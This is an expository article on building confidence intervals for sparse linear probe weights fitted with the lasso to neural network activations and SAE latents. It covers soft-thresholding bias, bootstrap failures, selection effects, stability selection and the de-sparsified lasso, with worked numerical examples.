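# Confidence intervals for sparse probe weights selected by the lasso

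## Sparse probes and what a probe weight can mean

A sparse probe is a linear model that predicts some property of a text, or of a neural network's answer to it, from a few of the values the network computes internally. Researchers usually fit one with the lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and interpret the remaining weights as a list of the places where the network represents the property. The weights depend on the sample of examples used to fit the probe, and a confidence interval expresses how much they would vary from one sample to another. In the early 2010s, statisticians worked out how to build such intervals for regressions with more candidate inputs than examples, which is the usual situation in probing. How useful the intervals are for studying a network depends on what a probe weight means.

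### Activations, candidates and probes

An activation is a number or vector that a network computes from an input on the way to its output. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces activations for every token. Some of these activations form the residual stream, a running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. Others are neurons, which are single numbers inside a layer, each the output of a fixed nonlinear function.

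Because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron is more likely to have a meaning of its own than a coordinate of the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason for probing neurons. It also describes the main obstacle, which is that a network may represent more features than it has neurons. In this condition, called superposition, one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

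Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around superposition. An SAE is a second network, trained to convert an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. Each entry in the list is an SAE latent and has a corresponding direction in activation space. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) used SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents, but trained its probes on at most 1,024 labelled examples.

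Neurons and latents can both serve as candidates, meaning the features that a researcher offers to the probe. Write $p$ for the number of candidates and $n$ for the number of examples. The researcher runs the network on $n$ inputs with known labels, records the $p$ candidate values for each (often at the last token), and leaves the network itself unchanged. A linear probe then predicts the label of example $i$ from

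$$b + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots + \beta_p x_{ip},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of candidate $j$, $\beta_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. The probe is sparse if only a few of the $\beta_j$ differ from zero.

### The lasso objective

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. With 16,000 candidates and 1,024 examples it has no unique answer, since infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well. One could instead look for the best subset of, say, ten candidates, but the number of subsets is astronomical and the exact search is computationally hard in general. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, replaces the search with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. For a numeric target $y_i$, and with all variables centred so that the constant drops out, it minimises

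$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + 2\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j| .$$

*On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models* (van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2014), one of the main papers on intervals for such weights, uses this form. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the factor 2 is there for convenience. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) gives an example with a numeric target. It uses linear probes, fitted with the lasso, to predict changes of state from the internal activations of a robot-control model.

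The lasso penalty removes weak candidates and also shrinks the weights of strong ones. Suppose there is one candidate, scaled to variance 1, whose sample covariance with the target is $c$. Least squares would give it the weight $c$. The lasso moves that weight towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping if it reaches zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a covariance of 0.30 gives a weight of 0.20, and a covariance of 0.07 gives a weight of 0. When there are many candidates, a candidate can have a nonzero weight only if its average product with the probe's prediction errors reaches $\lambda$ in size.

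Most probing concerns yes-or-no labels, such as whether a statement is true or whether an e-mail is spam. The probe then turns its weighted sum into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and the squared error gives way to the logistic loss. With $y_i$ equal to 0 or 1 and $\eta_i$ standing for the weighted sum for example $i$, constant included, the objective is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log\sigma(\eta_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\eta_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j| .$$

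*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) mostly trains its probes on this loss with a penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks the weights but does not in general make any of them exactly zero. Its later experiments try an absolute-value penalty, which does set weights to zero and so leaves a short list of nonzero ones.

In practice, researchers often filter the candidates before applying the lasso. For their spam probe in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) started with an SAE's 16,384 latents, kept the 1,024 whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic probe with the absolute-value penalty to those. Kantamneni and colleagues had used the same filter, keeping 16 or 128 latents for their main comparisons. Because the filter uses the labels, some selection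 has taken place before the lasso begins. The filter also depends on units, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledged, because latents do not share a common scale, and one with large values can pass the filter while separating the classes poorly. The lasso has a similar sensitivity, since a candidate with larger values needs a smaller weight for the same effect on the prediction and so incurs a smaller penalty. Rescaling every candidate to the same variance removes the problem.

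### A weight as a partial association

Suppose a probe for whether a text names a politician has two candidate latents, one active on politicians' names and the other on political content of any kind. Each would predict the label reasonably well alone. In a probe that includes both, the second latent's weight reflects only what that latent adds once the value of the first is known, which may be very little. In this sense, a weight in a regression with several inputs is a partial association.

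The exact statement is easiest for the whole population of examples, where sampling error plays no part. Let $X$ be the vector of candidates, including a constant, and $Y$ the target. The population weights are those of the best linear predictor that uses all the candidates:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{b}\; E\big[(Y - b^\top X)^2\big] = E[XX^\top]^{-1}E[XY].$$

For a single candidate $j$, let $\tilde X_j$ be the part of $X_j$ left over after the best linear prediction of $X_j$ from all the other candidates. Then

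$$\beta_j = \frac{E[\tilde X_j\,Y]}{E[\tilde X_j^2]} .$$

A candidate's weight is estimated using only the part of that candidate that the other candidates cannot predict linearly. The variance of this part, called the partial variance, is the denominator in the formula for the weight. When it is small, the data contain very little information about the weight.

The true relation does not have to be linear. In *Assumption Lean Regression*, Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) treat the weights as a description of the best linear approximation to it. Their definition requires only finite second moments and candidates that are not perfectly collinear. For the logistic case, they similarly define the population weights as the minimisers of the expected logistic loss. If the target is a linear function of the candidates plus noise, as van de Geer and colleagues assume, the population weights are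 the true weights in that function. Treating the weights as a best approximation suits probing, where there is little reason to believe that a label depends linearly on 16,000 latents.

The drawback is that a population weight depends on both the set of candidates and the population. Berk and colleagues point out that adding or dropping a correlated variable can change a coefficient a great deal, and can even reverse its sign. So "the weight of latent 4,112" is meaningful only if we specify which other latents were in the regression. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, show that when the true relation is curved, the best-fitting slope depends on the distribution of the inputs. A probe's inputs depend on the prompts, so news articles and chat transcripts could give different population weights for the same latent in the same network.

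### What "the probe relies on this direction" can mean

People who report a sparse probe often say that it relies on certain latents or directions. This could mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

The narrowest meaning of a probe weight concerns only the fitted probe, whose weights are known, so there is nothing to estimate. If candidate $j$ has fitted weight $\hat\beta_j$, average value $\mu_j$ and value $x_j$ on a given example, it moves the probe's weighted sum by $\hat\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$ relative to the sum's average. A candidate with weight zero therefore doesn't move it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use this formula for explanations that are true to the model, meaning the fitted predictor (here, the probe and not the network under study). They trained a linear model to predict death within five years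 from four variables in a health survey of 25,535 people, and left out body mass index. An explanation true to the model gave body mass index no importance, but one that followed the correlations in the data gave it some, because it varies with the variables the model used.

The right explanation depends on the question. A loan applicant wants to know what the bank's formula did with the application. A biologist who fits a lasso to gene expression data cares more about which genes matter than about that particular lasso, and wants the answer to hold in a new sample of patients. Interpretability researchers' questions are usually more like the biologist's.

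The population weight shows whether a candidate would add anything to the best linear predictor given unlimited data, which is the kind of question a biologist would ask. It is stricter than the data-based importance scores of Chen and colleagues, which share credit among correlated variables. We cannot read it off the fitted probe, because the fitted weights also reflect sampling noise and the penalty's shrinkage. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) makes the related, more general point that many models can predict about equally well while depending on different variables.

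*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses a sparse logistic probe to predict when a language model's answer is wrong, and takes the non-zero weights to identify the predictive features directly. This is true by construction as a description of that probe, but a claim about which features predict errors in general needs an estimate of uncertainty, which confidence intervals for population weights are meant to supply.

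The third claim, a causal one, is that the network uses the direction when it produces its output. One test is to run the network on one input but replace the activation's component along the direction with its value on another input. The resulting change in the output is the intervention effect. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) apply this test to a language model in *Pretty Linear Liars*. Another test, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) attributes to Elazar and colleagues, removes the direction from the activations and measures how much performance changes.

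No amount of data on candidates and labels can replace such a test. Two networks can be identical up to the layer under study but differ afterwards, so that a certain latent affects the output of only one of them. If the labels describe the input text, a probe at that layer has the same population weights in both networks, and even a perfectly accurate confidence interval could not tell them apart. The experiments in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this problem also arises in practice.

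### Standard errors, confidence intervals and coverage

If a researcher repeatedly drew a fresh set of $n$ examples and estimated the same weight each time, the estimates would vary. Their standard deviation is the standard error, which measures how far a typical estimate lies from the average estimate. In practice, the researcher has only one sample and uses a formula to estimate the standard error from it.

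A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a procedure that captures the target in 95% of repeated samples. If the estimates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the target, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. An estimate of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05 gives an interval from about 0.20 to 0.40. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains its target.

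An interval's centre matters as much as its width. If the estimates are normal but centred one standard error away from the target, the same method produces intervals that cover the target in only 83% of samples, and in only 48% if they are centred two standard errors away. Lasso weights are biased by design, which is one reason they need correcting before they are used to construct intervals.

Coverage describes the procedure, not any single interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, trace this point to Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s. Once the interval from 0.20 to 0.40 has been computed, the population weight either lies in it or does not, and 95% is not the probability that it does. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and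 confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found that people often misread intervals as giving that probability.

A confidence interval that contains zero does not show that the weight is zero. An interval from −0.05 to 0.25, for example, is as compatible with a weight of 0.2 as with a weight of zero. The stated coverage also holds only if all of its assumptions do. One assumption is that nobody used the results to decide which analyses to present, as Greenland and colleagues stress. This matters for sparse probes because the lasso uses the same data to choose which weights are presented.

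In the "repeated samples" that define a probe's confidence interval, normally only the choice of examples varies, while the network and the SAE stay fixed. The interval therefore doesn't account for variation from retraining the SAE.

### A running example

A case with two latents is enough to show most of the difficulties in numbers. Both latents have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The target is numeric and follows

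$$Y = 0.1\,X_1 + 0\cdot X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of both latents and has standard deviation 1. The researcher has $n = 2{,}000$ independent examples.

The population weights are 0.1 and 0 by construction, but the researcher does not know them. Latent 1 accounts for about 1% of the variance of the target, which is a weak but plausible signal for a single latent. Latent 2 correlates with the target because it correlates with latent 1, but it adds nothing once latent 1 is known. There are a thousand examples per candidate, so least squares has a unique solution and the lasso is not necessary, unlike in real probing, where data are scarce. The example contains no network, so the question of causal use does not arise. The researcher has to decide from 2,000 rows of data whether each latent has a non-zero population weight.

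## Why lasso weights came without standard errors, 1996–2010

If the researcher in the running example used least squares, a textbook formula would give a standard error for each weight. The lasso has no comparable formula. Tibshirani proposed an approximate one in 1996, but Knight and Fu pointed out in *Asymptotics for Lasso-type Estimators* (2000) that it gives a standard error of 0 to every weight that the lasso sets to 0. Taken literally, this would mean that there is no uncertainty about the weights of the candidates the lasso dropped. The approximation treats the lasso weights as a roughly linear function of the data, which they are not.

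### Soft-thresholding

The behaviour of the lasso is easiest to see when the candidates have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with each other in the sample. Let $c_j$ be the average product of candidate $j$ and the target, which in this case is also its least-squares weight. Multiplying out the square in the lasso objective gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\big(\beta_j^2 - 2c_j\beta_j + 2\lambda|\beta_j|\big).$$

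Each candidate now has a term of its own, so we can minimise the terms one at a time. For positive $\beta_j$ the slope is $2\beta_j - 2c_j + 2\lambda$, which reaches zero at $\beta_j = c_j - \lambda$. That solution is positive only if $c_j$ exceeds $\lambda$. Negative weights work the same way in mirror image, and if $c_j$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ the minimum is at 0, where $|\beta_j|$ has its kink. Therefore

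$$\hat\beta_j = \operatorname{sign}(c_j)\,\max(|c_j| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

Statisticians call this rule soft-thresholding. It applies the shift seen earlier with a single candidate to each candidate separately, so a penalty of 0.10 turns least-squares weights of 0.25 and 0.08 into 0.15 and 0. The rule creates two problems for confidence intervals. It makes the surviving weights too small, and it sets a weight to exactly zero for a whole range of samples.

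Latent 1 of the running example, taken on its own, has a true weight of 0.1, and with 2,000 examples its least-squares estimate has a standard error of about 0.022. A penalty of 0.10 is not excessive, because among 16,000 uncorrelated latents unrelated to the target, the largest $|c_j|$ would typically be about 0.09 by chance. At that penalty, the lasso gives latent 1 a weight of exactly zero in half of all samples, and the weight averages 0.009 across all samples. An interval extending the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side of the lasso weight would contain 0.1 in fewer than 1% of samples.

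A better standard error would not be enough to fix this, because the estimates do not follow a normal curve. Pötscher and Leeb worked out the exact distribution for this simple case in *On the Distribution of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2007). With 40 observations, a true value of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.05, the estimate is exactly zero with probability 0.15. The rest of the distribution consists of two pieces of normal curves, one for positive estimates and one for negative, each with a tail cut off.

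### A limit that depends on the unknown weights

When an exact distribution is awkward, statisticians usually look for the simpler one that it approaches as the sample grows. Knight and Fu found this limit for the lasso, keeping the number of candidates fixed and letting the penalty shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The scaled error $\sqrt{n}(\hat\beta - \beta)$ converges to the random vector $u$ that minimises

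$$-2u^\top W + u^\top C u + \lambda_0\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq 0} u_j\,\operatorname{sign}(\beta_j) + \lambda_0\sum_{j:\,\beta_j = 0}|u_j| .$$

Here $C$ is the limiting covariance matrix of the candidates, $W$ is normal noise with covariance $\sigma^2 C$, and $\lambda_0$ is the limit of $2\sqrt{n}\lambda$. The first two terms alone would give the least-squares result. The third adds a constant push towards zero for each non-zero weight, which produces bias. The fourth has a kink at zero, which produces the lump, but only for candidates whose true weight is zero. To use the formula, the researcher would already have to know which true weights are zero, but that is what they are trying to learn from the data.

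Knight and Fu's example closely resembles the running one. It has two candidates with a correlation of 0.97, the first with a positive true weight and the second with a true weight of zero. They tabulated the limit for several penalties, including one that would be only 0.011 in the running example. At this penalty, the second candidate's estimated weight is exactly zero with probability 0.525 and is nearly always positive otherwise. If the limit is converted to 2,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, the first weight is 0.043 too low on average and the second is 0.033 too high.

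Least-squares errors for two strongly correlated candidates usually go in opposite directions. When least squares overstates the first weight, it gives the second a negative weight, which the lasso tends to remove. When it understates the first weight, the second is positive and the lasso tends to keep it. The errors in the first weight therefore no longer average out, so it is biased, even though its variance falls to about a third of its least-squares value.

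### Weights close to zero

Even a large sample may not show which case applies. Suppose there is a single candidate, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the penalty equals one standard error, $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the true weight is zero, the lasso returns exactly zero in 68% of samples. If the true weight is also one standard error, it returns zero in 48% of samples, whether $n$ is 100 or a million. Yet for any fixed non-zero weight, the limiting distribution has no lump.

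These statements are compatible because a fixed weight is more standard errors from zero as the sample grows. A weight of 0.01 is one standard error from zero with 10,000 examples and ten with a million. The large-sample approximation eventually becomes accurate for that weight, but at that sample size it is still wrong for smaller ones. Statisticians call this non-uniform convergence. A confidence interval is supposed to have its stated coverage whatever the true weight is, and no sample size is large enough for this approximation to guarantee that.

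A heavier penalty makes this worse. For the lasso to drop null candidates (those with a population weight of zero) with a probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, the penalty has to shrink more slowly than the standard error. Pötscher and Leeb showed that the lasso then also drops real weights many standard errors from zero, as long as they are clearly smaller than the penalty. They criticized the "oracle" property claimed for some relatives of the lasso, which is that in large samples they perform as if the zero weights were known in advance. That claim assumes each true weight stays fixed as the sample grows, so it leaves out the small weights that cause the problem. Pötscher and Leeb also showed that the finite-sample distribution of these estimators cannot be estimated "in any reasonable sense".

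Researchers usually choose the penalty by cross-validation rather than theory, trying a range of penalties and keeping the one that predicts held-out examples best. In *Asymptotic Theory of K-fold Cross-validation in Lasso and the Validity of Bootstrap*, Choudhury and Das (2025) proved that, for a fixed number of candidate features, the resulting weights have errors of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ size, but the lasso does not reliably find the right set of non-zero weights even as the sample grows without limit. No other penalty would achieve both errors of that size and reliable selection.

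### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

When no formula for standard errors exists, researchers usually use the bootstrap. In the residual bootstrap, they fit the lasso, draw at random with replacement from its prediction errors, and add the draws to the fitted values to make an artificial data set. They refit the lasso to many such data sets to see how much the weights vary around the original fit. They hope that these weights vary in the same way as estimates from real data vary around the true weights.

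The bootstrap may misstate how often the lasso gives a null candidate a weight of zero. With the penalty at one standard error, the lasso gives a null candidate a non-zero weight in 32% of samples, and the bootstrap then treats that weight as the truth. If the least-squares estimate is two standard errors, the lasso weight is one standard error, and the lasso returns zero in 48% of the artificial data sets when the right figure is 68%. Another sample from the same population would give a different percentage. More data would not bring these percentages together, because the error in the starting weight shrinks at the same rate as the standard error and the penalty.

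When some weights are zero, the bootstrap distribution can converge to a distribution that is itself random. Knight and Fu described this problem informally in 2000, and Chatterjee and Lahiri proved it in *Asymptotic properties of the residual bootstrap for lasso estimators* (2010). Van de Geer and colleagues later noted that subsampling does not avoid this problem either.

In 2011 Chatterjee and Lahiri repaired the residual bootstrap by setting small lasso weights to zero before generating the artificial data. Knight and Fu had already considered something similar and warned that it might cause more problems in practice than it solved. Simulations in *Distributional Consistency of Lasso by Perturbation Bootstrap* (Das and Lahiri, 2017) give some support to this warning. They used ten candidates and noise whose variance depended on the candidates, which the residual bootstrap does not allow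 for. With 100 examples and normally distributed noise, nominal 90% intervals for a weight of 1 covered it 71% of the time with the residual bootstrap and 79% with the perturbation bootstrap. With 1,000 examples, coverage was 80% and 89%. So a valid bootstrap exists, and Choudhury and Das have extended it to cross-validated penalties, but the proofs assume a fixed number of candidates and the approximation can be poor at modest sample sizes.

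In *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, Harris and Breheny (2025) found that the ordinary bootstrap's coverage is too low even on average, which is a weaker requirement than correct coverage for each weight. They also found that the shortfall grows with the number of candidates.

### The best of 1,000 null candidates

An obvious alternative is to select candidates with the lasso, then refit only those by least squares and report ordinary standard errors. This removes the shrinkage, but the refit uses the same examples that the lasso used to select the candidates.

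Suppose 1,000 independent candidates are all null, meaning that their true weights are zero. Each has a z-score, its estimated weight divided by its standard error, which follows a standard normal distribution. The probability that all 1,000 z-scores lie between $-z$ and $z$ is $(2\Phi(z)-1)^{1000}$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This equals one half at $z \approx 3.4$, so the largest absolute z-score has a median of about 3.4. If a researcher refits a candidate with that score alone on the same data, the p-value (the chance of a z-score at least this extreme for a null candidate named in advance) is about 0.0007. The 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 5.4 standard errors away from zero, so it excludes the true weight.

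This result is typical, since half of all such data sets give a winner that looks even stronger. The lasso does the same search automatically. As the penalty falls from a high value, the candidate with the largest covariance with the target is the first to receive a weight. Filtering latents by the difference between class averages, as some probing studies do, is also such a search. The p-value would be valid if the refit used fresh examples, as in sample splitting.

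### When the lasso finds the right set

If the lasso could be relied on to select exactly the right candidates, the refit would be harmless, because the choice would no longer depend on chance. In 2006 Peng Zhao and Bin Yu described the condition for this, known as the irrepresentable condition. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, call it sufficient and almost necessary. Take a null candidate $k$ and regress it on the set $S$ of candidates with non-zero weights, which gives coefficients $a_{kj}$. The condition is that for every null candidate

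$$\Big|\sum_{j\in S}\operatorname{sign}(\beta_j)\,a_{kj}\Big| < 1 .$$

This happens because the lasso makes the relevant candidates' weights too small, which leaves each of them with a covariance of size $\lambda$ with the prediction errors. A null candidate that resembles the relevant ones then also has a covariance with the errors, equal to $\lambda$ times the sum above. If that covariance exceeds $\lambda$, the null candidate gets a weight too.

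Suppose two uncorrelated latents, one for names of politicians and one for names of parties, both have positive weights. A third latent, for political content in general, has a weight of zero but a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Adding the two correlations, each with the sign of its latent's weight, gives 1.2, so the lasso will keep selecting the third latent however many examples the researcher collects. If the two real weights had opposite signs, the sum would be 0 and this problem would not arise. The researcher therefore cannot check the condition without knowing which candidates are relevant and the signs of their weights.

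The running example satisfies the condition, since the sum is 0.95, but the margin is so small that sampling noise easily exceeds it. With a penalty of 0.05, latent 2 gets a non-zero weight in about 36% of samples. Omitting it in 97.5% of samples would require a penalty of about 0.27, which would almost certainly remove latent 1 as well. No penalty selects latent 1 and omits latent 2 in more than about 64% of samples. This correlation also widens an interval for latent 1's weight.

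### The elastic net

Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie described a related difficulty in 2005. When several candidates are strongly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one without much regard to which. If two candidates are exact duplicates, the weights 0.2 and 0, 0.1 and 0.1, or 0 and 0.2 all give the same predictions and the same total penalty. If they are near-duplicates, small chance differences in the sample determine which one it keeps. In the running example, latent 2 enters the lasso first in about 24% of samples because it has the larger sample covariance with the target in those samples.

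Their remedy, the elastic net, adds a second penalty $\kappa\sum_j \beta_j^2$ to the lasso objective. For the duplicates, the sum of squares is 0.04 if one candidate has all the weight and 0.02 if the weight is split equally, so the penalty is smaller for the equal split. Near-duplicates get similar weights, and the list of selected candidates becomes less erratic.

This stability does not bring the weights closer to the population weights. With unlimited data, $\lambda = 0.02$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the elastic net gives the two latents in the running example weights of 0.036 and 0.027. The lasso with the same $\lambda$ gives 0.08 and 0, much nearer to the true 0.1 and 0. The elastic net can still be the better choice for someone who wants to see every latent related to a label, but it does not limit the number of false selections, and its weights still have the bias and the lump at zero.

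### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann took a different approach, which was to control the number of false selections directly. Their method, stability selection, runs the lasso on many random halves of the data (they suggest about 100) and records how often it selects each candidate. The researcher keeps those whose selection frequency reaches a cutoff $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. If the lasso selects $q$ candidates on average from each half, the expected number $V$ of null candidates on the final list satisfies

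$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p} .$$

With 1,000 candidates, a cutoff of 0.9 and an average of 28 selections per half-sample, the expected number of false selections is below one. This bound holds at the actual sample size and does not require an estimate of the noise level.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples, each with 4,088 gene-expression measurements. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples to break any link with the outcome. The lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly. A version that also randomly varies the penalty on each candidate ranked all six above every shuffled gene. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this version can recover the right set even when the irrepresentable condition fails,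 provided the non-zero weights are large enough and no small group of candidates is too close to collinear.

The error bound itself assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing, which is mild, and that the null candidates are exchangeable, meaning roughly that each is as likely as any other to be selected by mistake. Meinshausen and Bühlmann conceded that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish, although the bound held up well in their experiments on real data. Exchangeability is hard to believe for SAE latents, where one null latent may correlate strongly with a relevant one while thousands of others do not.

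Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, modified the method by drawing the halves in complementary pairs. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) describes their bounds as free of both assumptions. The drawback is that an error now means selecting a candidate that the lasso would rarely pick from a sample half the size. Selecting a null latent that the lasso picks often, because it resembles a relevant one, does not count as an error.

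Near-duplicates can also cause stability selection to miss a real signal. With 1,000 examples, half the number in the running example, latent 1 enters the lasso first about 69% of the time and latent 2 about 31%. If the researcher keeps only the first candidate from each half, neither latent is likely to reach a cutoff of 0.9, even though one or the other appears every time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's definition also allows the researcher to count how often at least one member of a group is selected. The pair would then pass the cutoff, but the count would not show which latent has the non-zero weight. Even when a single latent passes easily, its selection frequency does not estimate its weight, so selection in 95% of halves does not give a 95% confidence interval. Intervals needed an estimator without the lump at zero, which statisticians obtained in the following years by correcting the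 lasso's bias.

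## The de-sparsified lasso, 2011–2014

Between 2011 and 2014, three groups developed nearly the same correction for the lasso's bias. Cun-Hui Zhang and Stephanie Zhang proposed it first. Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari developed a second version, and van de Geer and colleagues developed a third, which they extended beyond linear regression. All three versions start from the lasso weights and add back an estimate of what the penalty removed. The corrected weights are almost never exactly zero, so van de Geer and colleagues called the result the de-sparsified lasso. It is also called the debiased lasso or the lasso projection estimator.

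### Adding back what the penalty removed

Least squares leaves residuals (prediction errors) that have no covariance with any candidate in the sample. If some covariance remained, a change in that candidate's weight would reduce the error further. The lasso stops earlier, at the point where a better fit no longer outweighs the larger penalty. Its optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, describe this point exactly. Write $X$ for the table of candidate values, with one row per example and one column per candidate, and $y$ for the list of targets. Then the lasso weights $\hat\beta$ satisfy

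$$\frac{1}{n}X^\top(y - X\hat\beta) = \lambda\hat\kappa .$$

The left side lists each candidate's covariance with the residuals. On the right, $\hat\kappa_j$ is the sign of $\hat\beta_j$ if that weight is non-zero, and some number between −1 and 1 if it is zero. So the covariance has an absolute value of exactly $\lambda$ for every candidate the lasso keeps, and at most $\lambda$ for every candidate it drops.

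With uncorrelated candidates of variance 1, the correction adds the leftover covariance to the weight. In the earlier soft-thresholding example, a penalty of 0.10 turned least-squares weights of 0.25 and 0.08 into 0.15 and 0. The leftover covariances are 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 and 0.08 − 0 = 0.08. Adding them to the lasso weights restores the least-squares weights of 0.25 and 0.08, which removes the bias from the weights and the lump at zero from their distribution.

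Correlated candidates need another step, because the shrinkage of one weight also affects the residuals' covariance with the other candidates. Suppose that $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise, and let $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X/n$ be the sample covariance matrix of the candidates. Substituting for $y$ in the KKT conditions gives

$$\hat\Sigma(\hat\beta - \beta) + \lambda\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{n}X^\top\varepsilon .$$

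If $\hat\Sigma$ had an inverse, multiplying by it would untangle the weights, and adding $\hat\Sigma^{-1}\lambda\hat\kappa$ to the lasso weights would give least squares exactly. With more candidates than examples there is no inverse. Van de Geer and colleagues therefore use an approximate one, $\hat\Theta$, and define the corrected weights as

$$\hat b = \hat\beta + \hat\Theta\,\frac{1}{n}X^\top(y - X\hat\beta) .$$

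### Nodewise regression

Each row of a true inverse covariance matrix has a simple meaning. Row $j$ contains the weights for predicting candidate $j$ from all the other candidates, with their signs reversed and divided by candidate $j$'s partial variance. To estimate the row, one can therefore regress candidate $j$ on the others. There are too many other candidates for least squares, so van de Geer and colleagues use the lasso a second time:

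$$\hat\gamma_j = \arg\min_{\gamma}\ \frac{1}{n}\lVert X_j - X_{-j}\gamma\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda_j\lVert\gamma\rVert_1 .$$

Here $X_j$ is the column for candidate $j$, $X_{-j}$ contains all the other columns, $\lVert\gamma\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and $\lambda_j$ is a new penalty. This is nodewise regression. Row $j$ of $\hat\Theta$ has $1/\hat\tau_j^2$ in position $j$ and $-\hat\gamma_{j,k}/\hat\tau_j^2$ in every other position $k$, where

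$$\hat\tau_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\lVert X_j - X_{-j}\hat\gamma_j\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_j\lVert\hat\gamma_j\rVert_1 .$$

For two candidates, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.6 between them, soft-thresholding with a nodewise penalty of 0.1 gives a nodewise weight of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The residual variance is 1 − 2(0.5)(0.6) + 0.5² = 0.65, and the penalty term adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so $\hat\tau_1^2$ is 0.70. The first row of $\hat\Theta$ therefore has entries 1/0.70 = 1.43 and −0.5/0.70 = −0.71.

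Multiplying this row by $\hat\Sigma$ shows how close it is to a row of the exact inverse, which would give 1 and 0. The nodewise row gives (1 − 0.5 × 0.6)/0.70 = 1 and (0.6 − 0.5)/0.70 = 0.143. Because the first entry is 1, the correction completely removes the shrinkage of the first weight. Because the second entry is 0.143, the correction also adds 14.3% of the error in the second lasso weight to the first corrected weight, with its sign reversed. If the lasso makes the second weight 0.10 too low, this makes the first corrected weight about 0.014 too high.

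With nodewise regression, the share of any other weight's error that reaches weight $j$ is at most $\lambda_j/\hat\tau_j^2$, which in this example is 0.1/0.70, or about 0.14. Van de Geer and colleagues chose nodewise regression partly because it gives this kind of bound, which other ways of estimating an inverse covariance matrix, such as the graphical lasso, do not readily provide.

The method needs one lasso fit for the target and one for each candidate, so it is slow when there are many candidates. Harris and Breheny needed more than six hours on a laptop for a data set of 18,975 genes. For a numeric target, however, $\hat\Theta$ depends only on the candidates, so a researcher who probes the same activations for several numeric properties can compute it once.

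### From the error to an interval

The error in the corrected weights has two parts:

$$\sqrt n(\hat b - \beta) = W + \Delta, \qquad W = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\hat\Theta X^\top\varepsilon, \qquad \Delta = -\sqrt n(\hat\Theta\hat\Sigma - I)(\hat\beta - \beta) .$$

The first part, $W$, is a weighted sum of the noise. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $W$ is exactly normal for the given candidate values, with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2\hat\Omega$, where $\hat\Omega = \hat\Theta\hat\Sigma\hat\Theta^\top$. The remainder, $\Delta$, contains all the leaks. It has no convenient distribution, so the method ignores it and relies on its being small. The 95% interval is then

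$$\hat b_j \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\hat\Omega_{jj}/n} .$$

The noise level $\hat\sigma$ has to be estimated from the data. Van de Geer and colleagues use the scaled lasso, which estimates it together with the weights. With nodewise regression, $\hat\Omega_{jj}$ is the residual variance from the regression of candidate $j$, divided by $\hat\tau_j^4$.

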